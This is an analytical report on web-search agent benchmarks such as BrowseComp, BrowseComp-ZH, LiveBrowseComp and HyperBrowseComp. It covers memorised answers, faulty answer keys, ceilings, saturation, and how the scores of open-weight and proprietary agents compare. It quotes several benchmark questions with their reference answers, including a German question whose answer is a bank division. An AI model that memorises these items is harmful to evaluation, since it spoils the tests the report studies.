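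The LiveBrowseComp team tested whether its fresh questions were harder than BrowseComp's. It had discarded any question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes, whereas BrowseComp's writers used a limit of ten minutes. A separate group attempted questions from both English sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, and that the models' scores drop largely because memory no longer helps them. Some of the drop could have other causes, such as search engines covering recent, obscure pages poorly in ways that hurt agents more than people.

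The comparison with BrowseComp-ZH is weaker because the two sets differ in language and subject as well as age, and nobody gave the same people questions from both. Estimating how much of a BrowseComp-ZH score comes from memory would require a Chinese counterpart to LiveBrowseComp.

The team also argues that rankings on old questions no longer reliably predict rankings on fresh ones. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH (1 means an identical order). With only 11 models, that difference could be due to chance. It also depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.2, which ranks last on BrowseComp and sixth on the fresh questions, and whose BrowseComp score is probably one of the copied ones. The correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, calculated from the table, is 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without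 DeepSeek-V3.2. The evidence that agents score lower on fresh questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their order changes.

Scores on this version will also become harder to interpret unless the team keeps replacing its questions. A model trained in late 2026 may have training data that covers events from the start of that year, and the published questions can leak into that data too.

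### When two scores can be compared

Readers can rank two models by their scores if one team tested both models on the same questions, with the same tools, limits, judge and blocked sites, and if the gap is larger than chance would explain. Even then, the ranking applies only to that harness.

If each developer used its own harness, readers can use the scores to compare complete systems, as long as the edition, question set and way of counting attempts match. A different harness changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's BrowseComp-ZH score by 11 points, so a gap of less than about ten points between separate reports is not good evidence that one model is better.

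## How close each benchmark is to its ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a perfect agent could get. On BrowseComp-ZH, the ceiling may be below 100% because some reference answers could be wrong or incomplete. The record is 85.4%, so agents may have less than 14.6 points left to gain.

### Why a perfect agent would miss some questions

Some reference answers are wrong. The English BrowseComp misspells the novelist Tobias Smollett's name as "Smollet" in one answer, according to a public correction that Pang and colleagues quote. Most judges would probably still accept the correct spelling. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports a more serious mistake in a question about a book whose author later returned to acting. The author and the actor are two people with the same name, so an agent that checked every clue would reject the reference answer.

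Other questions have a second valid answer. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a professional video-game player's former team. The reference answer is Jin Air Green Wings, but the player had also belonged to Ever8 Winners, so an agent that gave that name would be right but get no point.

Clues and answers can also become outdated, such as the actress's "current husband" in the BrowseComp-ZH question about a television drama. A question may become impossible to answer if the page connecting its clues to the answer disappears. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the web make it hard to keep their answers stable.

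Finally, the judge can reject a correct answer, although this seems to be rare. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 verdicts by hand and disagreed with one. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) had three other models regrade 3,384 answers, and the overall score moved by at most 0.8 points. *LoHoSearch* (2026), another search benchmark, found that a single judge and grading prompt can be too strict or too lenient, so it averages the scores from two combinations of judge and prompt.

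### What audits have found

The best estimate of an error rate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Their method splits each question into requirements. A model then searches for evidence that a proposed answer meets each requirement and labels the requirement supported, not found or contradicted. They looked for questions where the reference answer failed a requirement or where several answers met them all. People then confirmed the suspected errors.

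Ten of the 200 sampled questions, or 5%, were faulty. With a sample of this size, the true rate of errors that this method can detect could be between about 3% and 9%. The method probably misses some errors, because it can find a second valid answer only if the model proposes it. The full BrowseComp may also have a higher error rate than BrowseComp-Plus, whose developers had already checked its questions against supporting documents.

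A benchmark with errors in 5% of its questions can have a ceiling above 95%, because an agent can still match the answer key on some of the faulty ones. In one such question, the writer had confused the author of an article about *The Little Mermaid* with a medal winner of the same name, but an agent could still name the film and score the point. If a question has two valid answers, a perfect agent will sometimes choose the one in the answer key.

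No audit or corrected version of BrowseComp-ZH seems to exist, so its ceiling is unknown. The closest analysis, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), covers BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch but counts the agents' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, rather than errors in the benchmarks.

Some BrowseComp-ZH questions may still have a second valid answer. Zhou and colleagues removed 115 of 404 candidate questions for this reason, but they could only check answers proposed by five systems from early 2025. The best of the five scored 42.9% on the final set, so stronger agents may find valid answers that all five missed.

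The number of ambiguous questions left in the final set depends on how good the five systems were at finding second answers. If they had an 80% chance of exposing each ambiguous question, the 115 they exposed would be 80% of about 144, leaving about 29. If each of these has two valid answers and a perfect agent picks one at random, it would get about half of them marked wrong. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

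| Chance of exposing an ambiguous question | Ambiguous questions left among the 289 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 98% |
| 80% | 29 | 95% |
| 60% | 77 | 87% |

These chances are guesses, and the current record is compatible with all three cases. In the last case, the best agent would already be within two points of the ceiling.

xbench-DeepSearch also seems to have no published audit. A question that an agent has answered correctly must be answerable, so agents' scores give a lower bound on the ceiling. In the test by Peng and colleagues that allowed retries, PrimeSeeker matched the reference answer on 91 of the 100 questions in DS-2505. Unless some of those matches were lucky guesses, that edition's ceiling was at least 91% when they ran the test. On DS-2510, ChatGPT-5-Pro's score of "75+" implies a ceiling of at least 75%. FinSearchComp and MedBrowseComp also appear to have had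 no independent audit.

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent some of these problems. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean set, includes only questions with a single answer that does not change over time. *LiveBrowseComp* excludes running totals such as box-office revenue.

### How quickly the errors halved

Going from 80% to 90% is only a ten-point gain, but it halves the number of errors. The time this takes, on average, is a useful measure of speed because it can compare benchmarks with very different scores. If the error rate falls from *e*<sub>0</sub> to *e*<sub>1</sub> in *t* months, the halving time is

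*T* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*e*<sub>0</sub>/*e*<sub>1</sub>).

On BrowseComp-ZH, the lowest error rate fell from 57.1% in late April 2025 to 15.6% in mid-March 2026, when *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* appeared. Over those 10.6 months, the error rate halved about every 5.7 months on average.

The calculation assumes that an agent can reach 100%. If the ceiling is 95%, MiroThinker-H1's 84.4% leaves 10.6 points of avoidable error instead of 15.6, and the halving time drops to 4.6 months. A lower ceiling always makes past progress look faster because it subtracts the same number of points from both error rates, which is a larger share of the later, smaller one.

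| Benchmark | First score | Later best score | Halving time, ceiling 100% | Halving time, ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH, to March 2026 | 42.9% (Apr 2025) | 84.4% | 5.7 months | 4.6 months |
| BrowseComp-ZH, to October 2026 | 42.9% (Apr 2025) | 85.4% | 9 months | 7 months |
| DS-2505 | 67.0% (May 2025) | 82% (early 2026) | 10 months | 8 months |
| DS-2510 | 75+ (Aug 2025) | none clearly higher | – | – |
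| FinSearchComp, T2 and T3 | 54.2% (Aug 2025) | 73.9% (Mar 2026) | 9 months | 7 months |
| MedBrowseComp, 605 questions | 30.1% (May 2025) | 56.5% (Mar 2026) | 15 months | 13 months |

The 82% score on DS-2505 comes from Wizwand, and its date is approximate. The halving time estimated for MedBrowseComp is probably too short, because the first tests on the full set included no deep-research agents. The recruiting and marketing sets have no halving time because they have had only one round of tests.

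DS-2510 has no halving time because its first leader is still unbeaten. Among companies other than OpenAI, the best score rose from xAI's "40+" in August 2025 to MiroThinker-H1's 72.0% in March 2026, which would mean errors halved about every seven months. This estimate is rough because it compares a finished product with a research agent.

Chance makes some of these estimates very uncertain. For a single run on *n* questions, the standard error of the logarithm of an error rate *e* is about √((1 − *e*)/(*ne*)). If both BrowseComp-ZH scores came from single runs, the halving time to March 2026 could be from 4.6 to 7.3 months. For DS-2505, which has 100 questions, the range is about six months to five years, which is too wide to tell whether progress there was slower.

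An average also hides changes in speed. On BrowseComp-ZH, errors halved every 4.8 months until December 2025. At the pace of the following ten months, halving them would take 28 months. If the ceiling is 95% rather than 100%, halving the remaining gap would take 20 months, and if it is 87%, only five or six. Nobody has measured the ceiling, so it is unclear whether progress has nearly stopped or agents are still quickly closing a small remaining gap.

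### Three signs of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when better agents no longer get visibly higher scores. People usually infer saturation when the top agents have almost equal scores, the record stops rising, or labs stop reporting the benchmark, but each of these signs can have another cause. The table applies the first two signs to the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Top scores | Gain in the best score |
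|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 81.3% to 85.4% | 4 points since December 2025 |
| DS-2505 | 78% to 82% | 4 points since August 2025 |
| DS-2510 | 72% to 75+ | none since August 2025 |
| FinSearchComp, T2 and T3 | 73.7% to 73.9% | none since March 2026 |
| MedBrowseComp | 54.2% to 56.5% | none since March 2026 |

On all five sets, the top scores are within sampling error of each other, so they can't be ranked. Scores can be this close well below a benchmark's ceiling if it has too few questions to separate similar agents. On the first DS-2510 list, for example, the ten products behind ChatGPT-5-Pro were also too close to rank, and they scored only between 30% and 40%.

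BrowseComp-ZH evidently fails to show some real differences between strong models. *LiveBrowseComp* reports nearly equal scores on it for GPT-5.4 (75.3%) and Kimi K2.6 (74.8%), but on fresh questions GPT-5.4 led by 43.2% to 31.7%, more than chance would explain. The BrowseComp-ZH scores may be close because Kimi had memorized answers, rather than because the benchmark has a low ceiling.

A benchmark's best score can stop rising because nobody has tested a better agent. The best score on MedBrowseComp has not risen since March 2026, but at 56.5% it is unlikely to be near the benchmark's ceiling. Few groups have published MedBrowseComp scores.

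DS-2505 has had more tests, and its record of about 82% is still at least nine points below the ceiling. PrimeSeeker solved 91 questions with retries but scores 76% in ordinary tests. Much of the remaining gap is therefore due to agents that can find an answer but don't do so reliably. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem on an unspecified edition of xbench-DeepSearch. GPT-5-mini scored 45% in single attempts, but when given four attempts, it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly at least once.

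When labs stop reporting a benchmark, that is the weakest sign that it is near its ceiling, because companies also drop benchmarks their competitors don't use. BrowseComp-ZH has disappeared from several major releases, but Alibaba still used it in July 2026 for a model that operates apps and websites. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives this model 75.0% on BrowseComp-ZH and 64.1% on BrowseComp. It also lists GPT-5.5 at 90.1% on BrowseComp, but gives no BrowseComp-ZH score for it.

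Labs still report the English BrowseComp even though its scores are higher. In the November comparison in *Beam Model Technical Report*, scores range from 44.4% for Nemotron 3 Ultra to 91.2% for Kimi K3. The benchmark can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but Kimi K3 can gain at most 8.8 points, or 3.8 if the ceiling is 95%.

BrowseComp-ZH is the most likely of the five sets to be near its ceiling. DS-2505 no longer separates good agents well, but its top scores can still rise. The lack of progress on the other three is due more to how few strong systems have published scores than to the questions themselves.

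### Harder sets leave much more room

Agents can score well on older benchmarks without having mastered web search. In *LoHoSearch*, an agent that summarised its long searches scored 63.9% on BrowseComp but 11.3% on the paper's new questions.

HyperBrowseComp, from October 2026, is a broader test. Aji and colleagues had native or highly proficient speakers write questions in 13 languages, including Chinese. The answers are short, but the evidence may be in a video, a scanned book or a map.

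One German question describes a video of a YouTuber driving through a city in the truck-driving game ETS2. The YouTuber remarks that the developers put a speed-limit sign on the correct post but modelled the pavement wrongly. The agent has to find the video, work out where the post stands in real life, and identify a bank a few metres back along the street. It must then use the bank's pay report for 2010 to name the business with the second-highest operating profit. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

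A second person checked that each answer was correct and unique. If several answers seemed possible, the writer added a "fingerprint", a detail that confirms the right source but is useless for finding it. For example, a question about a book might add that the book contains exactly 13 pictures of cats.

Aji and colleagues also tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory. They gave 500 questions to seven models without internet access. For 121 of them, at least one model answered correctly. They removed the 54 that two or more models answered correctly, plus 23 that only one model did but with answers too specific to guess by luck, leaving 423 questions.

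They tested five models with their owners' built-in search tools, and three of them with Exa, an independent search service.

| Model | Built-in search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.6% | – |

Current agents may be able to beat the best score, 31.68%. All five models tested come from Google or OpenAI, and each had at most 25 research steps per question, compared with MiroThinker's 300 turns on BrowseComp-ZH. The leading company also depended on the search tool. Using Exa lowered both Gemini scores and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's, perhaps because Google's models work especially well with Google search.

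### People did about as well as the best model

Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to answer 30 of the questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The speakers could use the web but not AI, and could give up after an hour.

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Median time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 35 minutes |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 minutes |
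| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58 minutes |
| All | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 55 minutes |

The two-question difference in the totals could easily be due to chance. People and the model solved only eight of the same questions, so together they solved 20 of the 30. At least two thirds of this sample was therefore answerable, which suggests that faulty questions are not the main cause of the low scores on the full set.

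These questions may be easier for people than those in the English BrowseComp, of which people solved 30% in the *LiveBrowseComp* comparison. Models, however, score far higher on BrowseComp. The comparison is loose because the people, languages and time limits differed, but it fits the evidence that models benefit from memory on the older BrowseComp questions.

### Scores by language

The table shows the best configuration for each company.

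| Language | Questions | Gemini 3.7 Flash, built-in search | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 25 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Arabic | 32 | 53.1% | 37.5% |
| Filipino | 36 | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Uzbek | 19 | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| Chinese | 34 | 41.2% | 29.4% |
| Telugu | 34 | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Korean | 35 | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| Indonesian | 39 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Javanese | 35 | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Russian | 22 | 22.7% | 9.1% |
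| Thai | 39 | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Spanish | 35 | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| German | 38 | 13.2% | 21.1% |

The order of the languages is a poor measure of how well the models know each one. German comes last for Gemini and Uzbek fourth, probably because different people wrote the questions for each language and some wrote harder ones. The Chinese score of 41.2% is based on only 34 questions, so its margin of error is about 17 points. All five models did somewhat better in Chinese than on the whole set, but even the best missed more than half of the Chinese questions.

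### How much of the difficulty comes from video and images

About 64% of the questions need evidence other than plain text. Video is a source for 39% of them and images for 18%, and a question can use both. The table compares questions with and without each source, using built-in search. The "without" rows are calculated from the published totals.

| Questions | Number | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
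|---|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 165 | 32.1% | 25.5% | 19.4% |
| Without video | 258 | 31.4% | 25.6% | 19.0% |
| With images | 78 | 16.7% | 15.4% | 10.3% |
| Without images | 345 | 35.1% | 27.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary web pages only | 41 | 43.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |

Video made almost no difference, perhaps because agents can often use a video's captions or description instead of watching it. Questions that mention a video may be harder, though. All five models failed on 35 of the 47 questions (74%) whose English translation contains the word "video", compared with 58% of the whole set.

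Questions with images were clearly harder, but there are too few of them to explain the low overall score. Excluding them would raise Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by only about three points.

The "web pages only" row gives a rough upper estimate of how much all the special sources and tasks, including scanned books, maps and arithmetic, lower the score together. If Gemini 3.7 Flash did as well on every question as on the 41 in that row, it would score 44% instead of 32%. It would still miss more than half, so most of the difficulty seems to come from finding obscure pages and connecting the clues. The estimate is imprecise because a score on 41 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points.

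## Whether open-weight agents caught up with proprietary ones

By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight agents had caught up with proprietary ones on published scores. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 91.2% on the English BrowseComp in July, compared with 91.5% for the best single proprietary agent. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro holds the record on BrowseComp-ZH, but this is weaker evidence because the newest American models have no scores on that benchmark. In LiveBrowseComp's tests of models released up to April 2026, the proprietary ones were still ahead.

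### Points and months

The gap in points is the best proprietary score minus the best open-weight score as of a given date. The gap in months, or lag, is the time between the first proprietary system to reach a score and the first open-weight system to match it. On BrowseComp-ZH, for example, GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) both scored 65.0%, so the lag at that score was four months. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, the best proprietary score was Gemini 3 Pro's 66.8%, so the gap was 1.8 points.

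If the best proprietary score rises by *r* points a month, a developer *L* months behind will trail by about *r* × *L* points. A three-month lag means a gap of nine points when the leaders gain three points a month, but only about one point when they gain 0.3. The gap in points can therefore shrink because the leaders have slowed down, even if the followers are still as many months behind.

### BrowseComp-ZH: from 20 points behind to level

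The table uses the highest published scores for models released by each date. The one exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026 but had no score this high until October. A negative gap means the open-weight model is ahead. The table omits MiroThinker-H1 for now because its status needs a separate explanation.

| Date | Best open-weight | Best US proprietary | Gap | Best Chinese proprietary | Gap |
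|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 23.2% | OpenAI DeepResearch, 42.9% | 19.7 | Doubao, 26.0% | 2.8 |
| Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1, 49.2% | GPT-5, 65.0% | 15.8 | no new score | – |
| End of Dec 2025 | GLM-4.7, 66.6% | GPT-5.2, 76.1% | 9.5 | Seed 1.8, 81.3% | 14.7 |
| Mid-Mar 2026 | MiroThinker-1.7, 75.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78.2% | 2.9 | Seed 2.0 Pro, 82.4% | 7.1 |
| Oct 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 85.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78.2% | −7.2 | Seed 2.0 Pro, 82.4% | −3.0 |

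The 19.7-point gap at launch mostly reflects web access, which OpenAI DeepResearch had and DeepSeek-R1 lacked. Among models answering from memory, o1 led R1 by only 5.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. o1 had come out about a month before R1. Zhou and colleagues did not test any open-weight model in a search harness, so the gap between open and proprietary search agents at launch is unknown.

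In September 2025, VentureBeat's *The DeepSeek moment for AI agents is here* reported that Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.7%, second only to OpenAI's o3 at 58.1%, a gap of about 11 points. Those figures came from Alibaba, which built Tongyi DeepResearch. But GPT-5 had come out a month earlier, and Peng and colleagues list a slightly higher open-weight score, 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap between those two models was about 16 points.

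In December, the gap between open-weight and proprietary agents grew from under two points when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out to 11 when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. ByteDance's Seed 1.8, a Chinese proprietary model, widened it to almost 15 points by the end of the month, a larger lead than any American model had at the time.

The March figures show how much missing scores can matter. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroThinker-1.7 scores 8.5 points higher on BrowseComp-ZH than Gemini 3 Pro, which has the best score listed for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, at 66.8%. The paper gives no BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Other teams later published scores for several American models that were already available in March, including 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 78.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With those scores included, MiroThinker-1.7 is about three points behind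 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

By October, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had outscored every proprietary system with a published score, but its lead over Seed 2.0 Pro was within the margin of error. In the *LiveBrowseComp* harness, it trailed Seed by almost five points.

### MiroThinker-H1 changes the answer

MiroThinker-H1 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp-ZH in March, so whether open-weight or proprietary agents were ahead depends on how it is classified. Steel.dev, a website that collects BrowseComp results, notes that MiroMind's public repository calls H1 proprietary. Steel.dev itself lists H1's weights as "uncertain" because MiroMind has not disclosed exactly which models the system uses.

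Outsiders cannot download and run H1, so it is best classed as proprietary. The table uses scores from MiroMind's March report to show how much this classification affects the comparison between open-weight and proprietary agents.

| Benchmark | H1 | Best other open-weight | Best other proprietary | Gap if H1 is proprietary | Gap if H1 is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 84.4% | MiroThinker-1.7, 75.3% | Seed 2.0 Pro, 82.4% | 9.1 | −2.0 |
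| DS-2510 | 72.0% | MiroThinker-1.7, 62.0% | GPT-5, 75.0% | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| FinSearchComp, T2 and T3 | 73.9% | MiroThinker-1.7, 67.9% | GPT-5.2, 73.8% | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| BrowseComp | 88.2% | Qwen3.5-397B, 78.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.9% | 9.6 | −2.3 |

In March, open-weight agents were level with proprietary ones on all four benchmarks if H1 counts as open-weight, but 6 to 13 points behind if it counts as proprietary. There is a case for counting it as open-weight, since it builds on a public model and other developers could write their own verifiers. But that would take work, and no one has shown that MiroThinker-1.7 scores as high with another developer's verifier.

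Wizwand's *Web browsing* ranked Argus-35B-A3B first on BrowseComp-ZH in mid-2026, with 83.4% for a version labelled "Parallel". The name suggests that its developers started from one of Alibaba's open models, but it is unclear whether they have published their own weights. If they have, open-weight agents were within a point of H1 before DeepSeek-V4-Pro's record was published.

### The two measures disagree on DS-2510

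On DS-2510, the highest open-weight score by October 2026 was GLM-5.2's 72.0%, three points below GPT-5's 75.0%. Another published score for GPT-5 is 66%, which would put GLM-5.2 six points ahead. The benchmark has 100 questions, so either difference could be due to chance.

The same gap looks very large in months, but the lag is a poor measure here because it grows every month that open-weight models stay three points behind, and a three-point difference may be noise. The official DS-2510 list gives OpenAI's ChatGPT-5-Pro "75+", from a test that xbench dates to August 2025, before the October edition came out. By October 2026, no open-weight model had a published score that high, and no newer OpenAI model seems to have a published score above 75% either.

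In finance, the gap shrank from about 17 points to 6. When Hu and colleagues tested models on FinSearchComp in August 2025, before publishing it, the web version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, answered about 37% of the T2 and T3 questions correctly, compared with 54% for Grok 4. By March 2026, MiroThinker-1.7 was six points behind GPT-5.2, and chance could explain a gap that size on 391 questions. MedBrowseComp has no recent score from an American lab, so it doesn't show whether the gap closed in medicine.

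### The English BrowseComp in 2026

The English BrowseComp is a useful check because most large labs report it and its margin of error is smaller. The table leaves out H1 and systems that run several agents at once. All the proprietary systems in it are American. The last column shows the open-weight model's error rate divided by the proprietary one's, so 2.0 means the open-weight model makes twice as many errors.

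| Date | Best open-weight | Best proprietary | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 8.9% | OpenAI DeepResearch, 51.5% | 42.6 | 1.9 |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 60.2% | ChatGPT agent, 68.9% | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 67.6% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 77.9% | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Mar 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B, 78.6% | GPT-5.4 Pro, 89.3% | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.4% | GPT-5.5 Pro, 90.1% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
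| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3, 91.2% | Claude Opus 5, 90.8% | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sep 2026 | Kimi K3, 91.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Most of these scores are on Steel.dev's list. One list is not enough, as the November row shows. The best open-weight entry that month in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* is MiroThinker-v1.0-72B, at 47.1%, which would make the gap 22 points. But that list omits Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 60.2% in *BrowseComp*, an earlier version of Steel.dev's list.

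The most recent BrowseComp scores come from the labs. Kimi's announcement gives 91.2% for K3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the same score for Opus 5 from Anthropic's launch table. OpenAI lists no score for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since September don't seem to have public BrowseComp scores.

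K3 is therefore level with the best proprietary models. It leads Opus 5 by about five questions and trails Astra by about four. Differences between systems at this level could plausibly be due to chance unless they reach about 28 questions, or two points.

Moonshot planned to release K3's weights but had not done so when it launched the model. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that outside developers could not yet run or inspect K3, and warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms, but few outsiders can afford the hardware to check the score. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on systems with at least 64 accelerators,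 the specialised chips that run AI models.

The result also depends on one model, K3. The next-best single open-weight agent on Steel.dev's October list is AREX-2, at 84.0%, seven points below K3. AREX-2 has only 27 billion parameters but nearly matches GPT-5.5, which scored 84.4% in April. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained it from an Alibaba model and released the weights and the test harness.

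American open-weight models have not caught up. The best on the list, Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter Inkling, scored 77.1%, 14 points below K3, which came out the same month. Chinese proprietary models lost their lead in English early. In February, Qwen3.5-397B was already slightly ahead of Seed 2.0 Pro (77.3%) in English, while Seed still led the Chinese open-weight models on BrowseComp-ZH.

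Proprietary systems regain a small lead when multi-agent results are counted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents, according to R&D World (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.2% with four agents. K3 has no published multi-agent score. Moonshot's earlier K2.5 gained 3.5 points from its "Agent Swarm", so K3 might also gain, though it has less room to improve.

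### From seven months behind to none

The next table shows how long open-weight models took to match a proprietary model's score, in whole months between the models' release dates.

| Benchmark | Open-weight model | Score | First proprietary system at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | DeepSeek-V3.1, Aug 2025 | 49.2% | o3, Apr 2025 | 4 months |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2, Dec 2025 | 65.0% | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 4 months |
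| | MiroThinker-1.7, Mar 2026 | 75.3% | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 3 months |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Apr 2026 | 85.4% | none | none |
| BrowseComp | Tongyi DeepResearch, Sep 2025 | 43.4% | OpenAI DeepResearch, Feb 2025 | 7 months |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 60.2% | ChatGPT agent, Jul 2025 | 4 months |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2, Dec 2025 | 67.6% | ChatGPT agent, Jul 2025 | 5 months |
| | Qwen3.5-397B, Feb 2026 | 78.6% | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | under 1 month |
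| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Apr 2026 | 83.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 2 months |
| | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 91.2% | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 2 months ahead |

The lag fell on both benchmarks, but a fraction of a point can change an individual entry a lot. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December. If the two scores are treated as equal, Qwen's lag is two months instead of almost zero.

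K3's two-month lead is even less certain. Its score is 1.1 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's from April and 1.9 above GPT-5.4 Pro's from March, and chance could explain either difference. K3 may therefore have matched in July what OpenAI achieved three or four months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro costs ten times as much as K3 per input token and 12 times as much per output token.

### Missing scores affect both sides

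Neither the newest proprietary models nor K3, the strongest open-weight model on the English set, has a BrowseComp-ZH score. K3 scored almost eight points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in English, so the October comparison probably leaves out the best proprietary and open-weight systems.

If K3, Opus 5 and Astra did about as well in Chinese as in English, all three would beat V4-Pro's 85.4% and score about the same as one another. This is a guess, though the English and Chinese scores of each of MiroMind's three agents differ by less than five points. The missing scores are a good reason to doubt that V4-Pro is the best system on BrowseComp-ZH, but they are not evidence that the best open-weight model trails the best proprietary one.

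### Labs choose their own harnesses

Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own models. For K3, Moonshot summarised the search record whenever it reached 300,000 tokens, following a method from Anthropic's model reports. K3 still scored 90.4% without any context management, so its high score did not depend on the summaries. Anthropic gave Opus 5 up to 10 million tokens per question and used another Claude model as the judge. Both labs let their models search at length, and their scores are best read as comparisons of complete systems.

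Leaked answers could also affect a close comparison. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more questions with unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%, according to the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*. In a version with several agents, the company found 11 such questions, and eight answers were still correct when it reran them without the leaks. The open-weight agents that Pang and colleagues audited lost between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Moonshot doesn't mention blocking leaked answers in its notes on the BrowseComp test. Even a small loss would put K3 behind Opus 5, though still within the margin of error.

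*LiveBrowseComp* provides the broadest comparison in a shared harness, with four proprietary and seven open-weight models. On its fresh questions, every proprietary model scored higher than every open-weight one. The lowest proprietary score was 40.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the highest open-weight score was 38.3%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the two kinds of model were equally good, the probability of this complete separation would be 1 in 330. Model age does not explain the gap, since the three newest models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were all open-weight.

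This is good evidence that proprietary models were still ahead in the spring of 2026, but the best one led the best open-weight model by only about five points. The harness also had no context management, which may have put open-weight models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.1% in Pang and colleagues' harness, which had context management, and this was higher than any score in the original comparison. They list 51.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, copied from another report. That is too close to DeepSeek's score to show a real difference, and it is oddly high for a model whose successor scored 40.0%.

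### The leaders slowed down near the ceiling

Open-weight and proprietary scores on the English BrowseComp converged partly because proprietary scores had little room left to rise. The best proprietary score rose 11.4 points between December 2025 and March 2026, but only 2.2 points over the next six months. A four-month lag would produce a gap of about 15 points at the earlier rate but only 1.5 at the later one, which is too small to detect. K3's result is therefore compatible with Moonshot still being several months behind.

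The error rates support a more mixed conclusion. Between December and April, the gap narrowed from 10.3 points to 6.7, but open-weight models went from making 1.5 times as many errors as proprietary ones to 1.7 times as many. The gap in points shrank because both groups were approaching the maximum score. K3, however, made about as many errors as the leaders. It also cut the best open-weight error rate from 16.6% to 8.8% in three months, an improvement too large to be noise.

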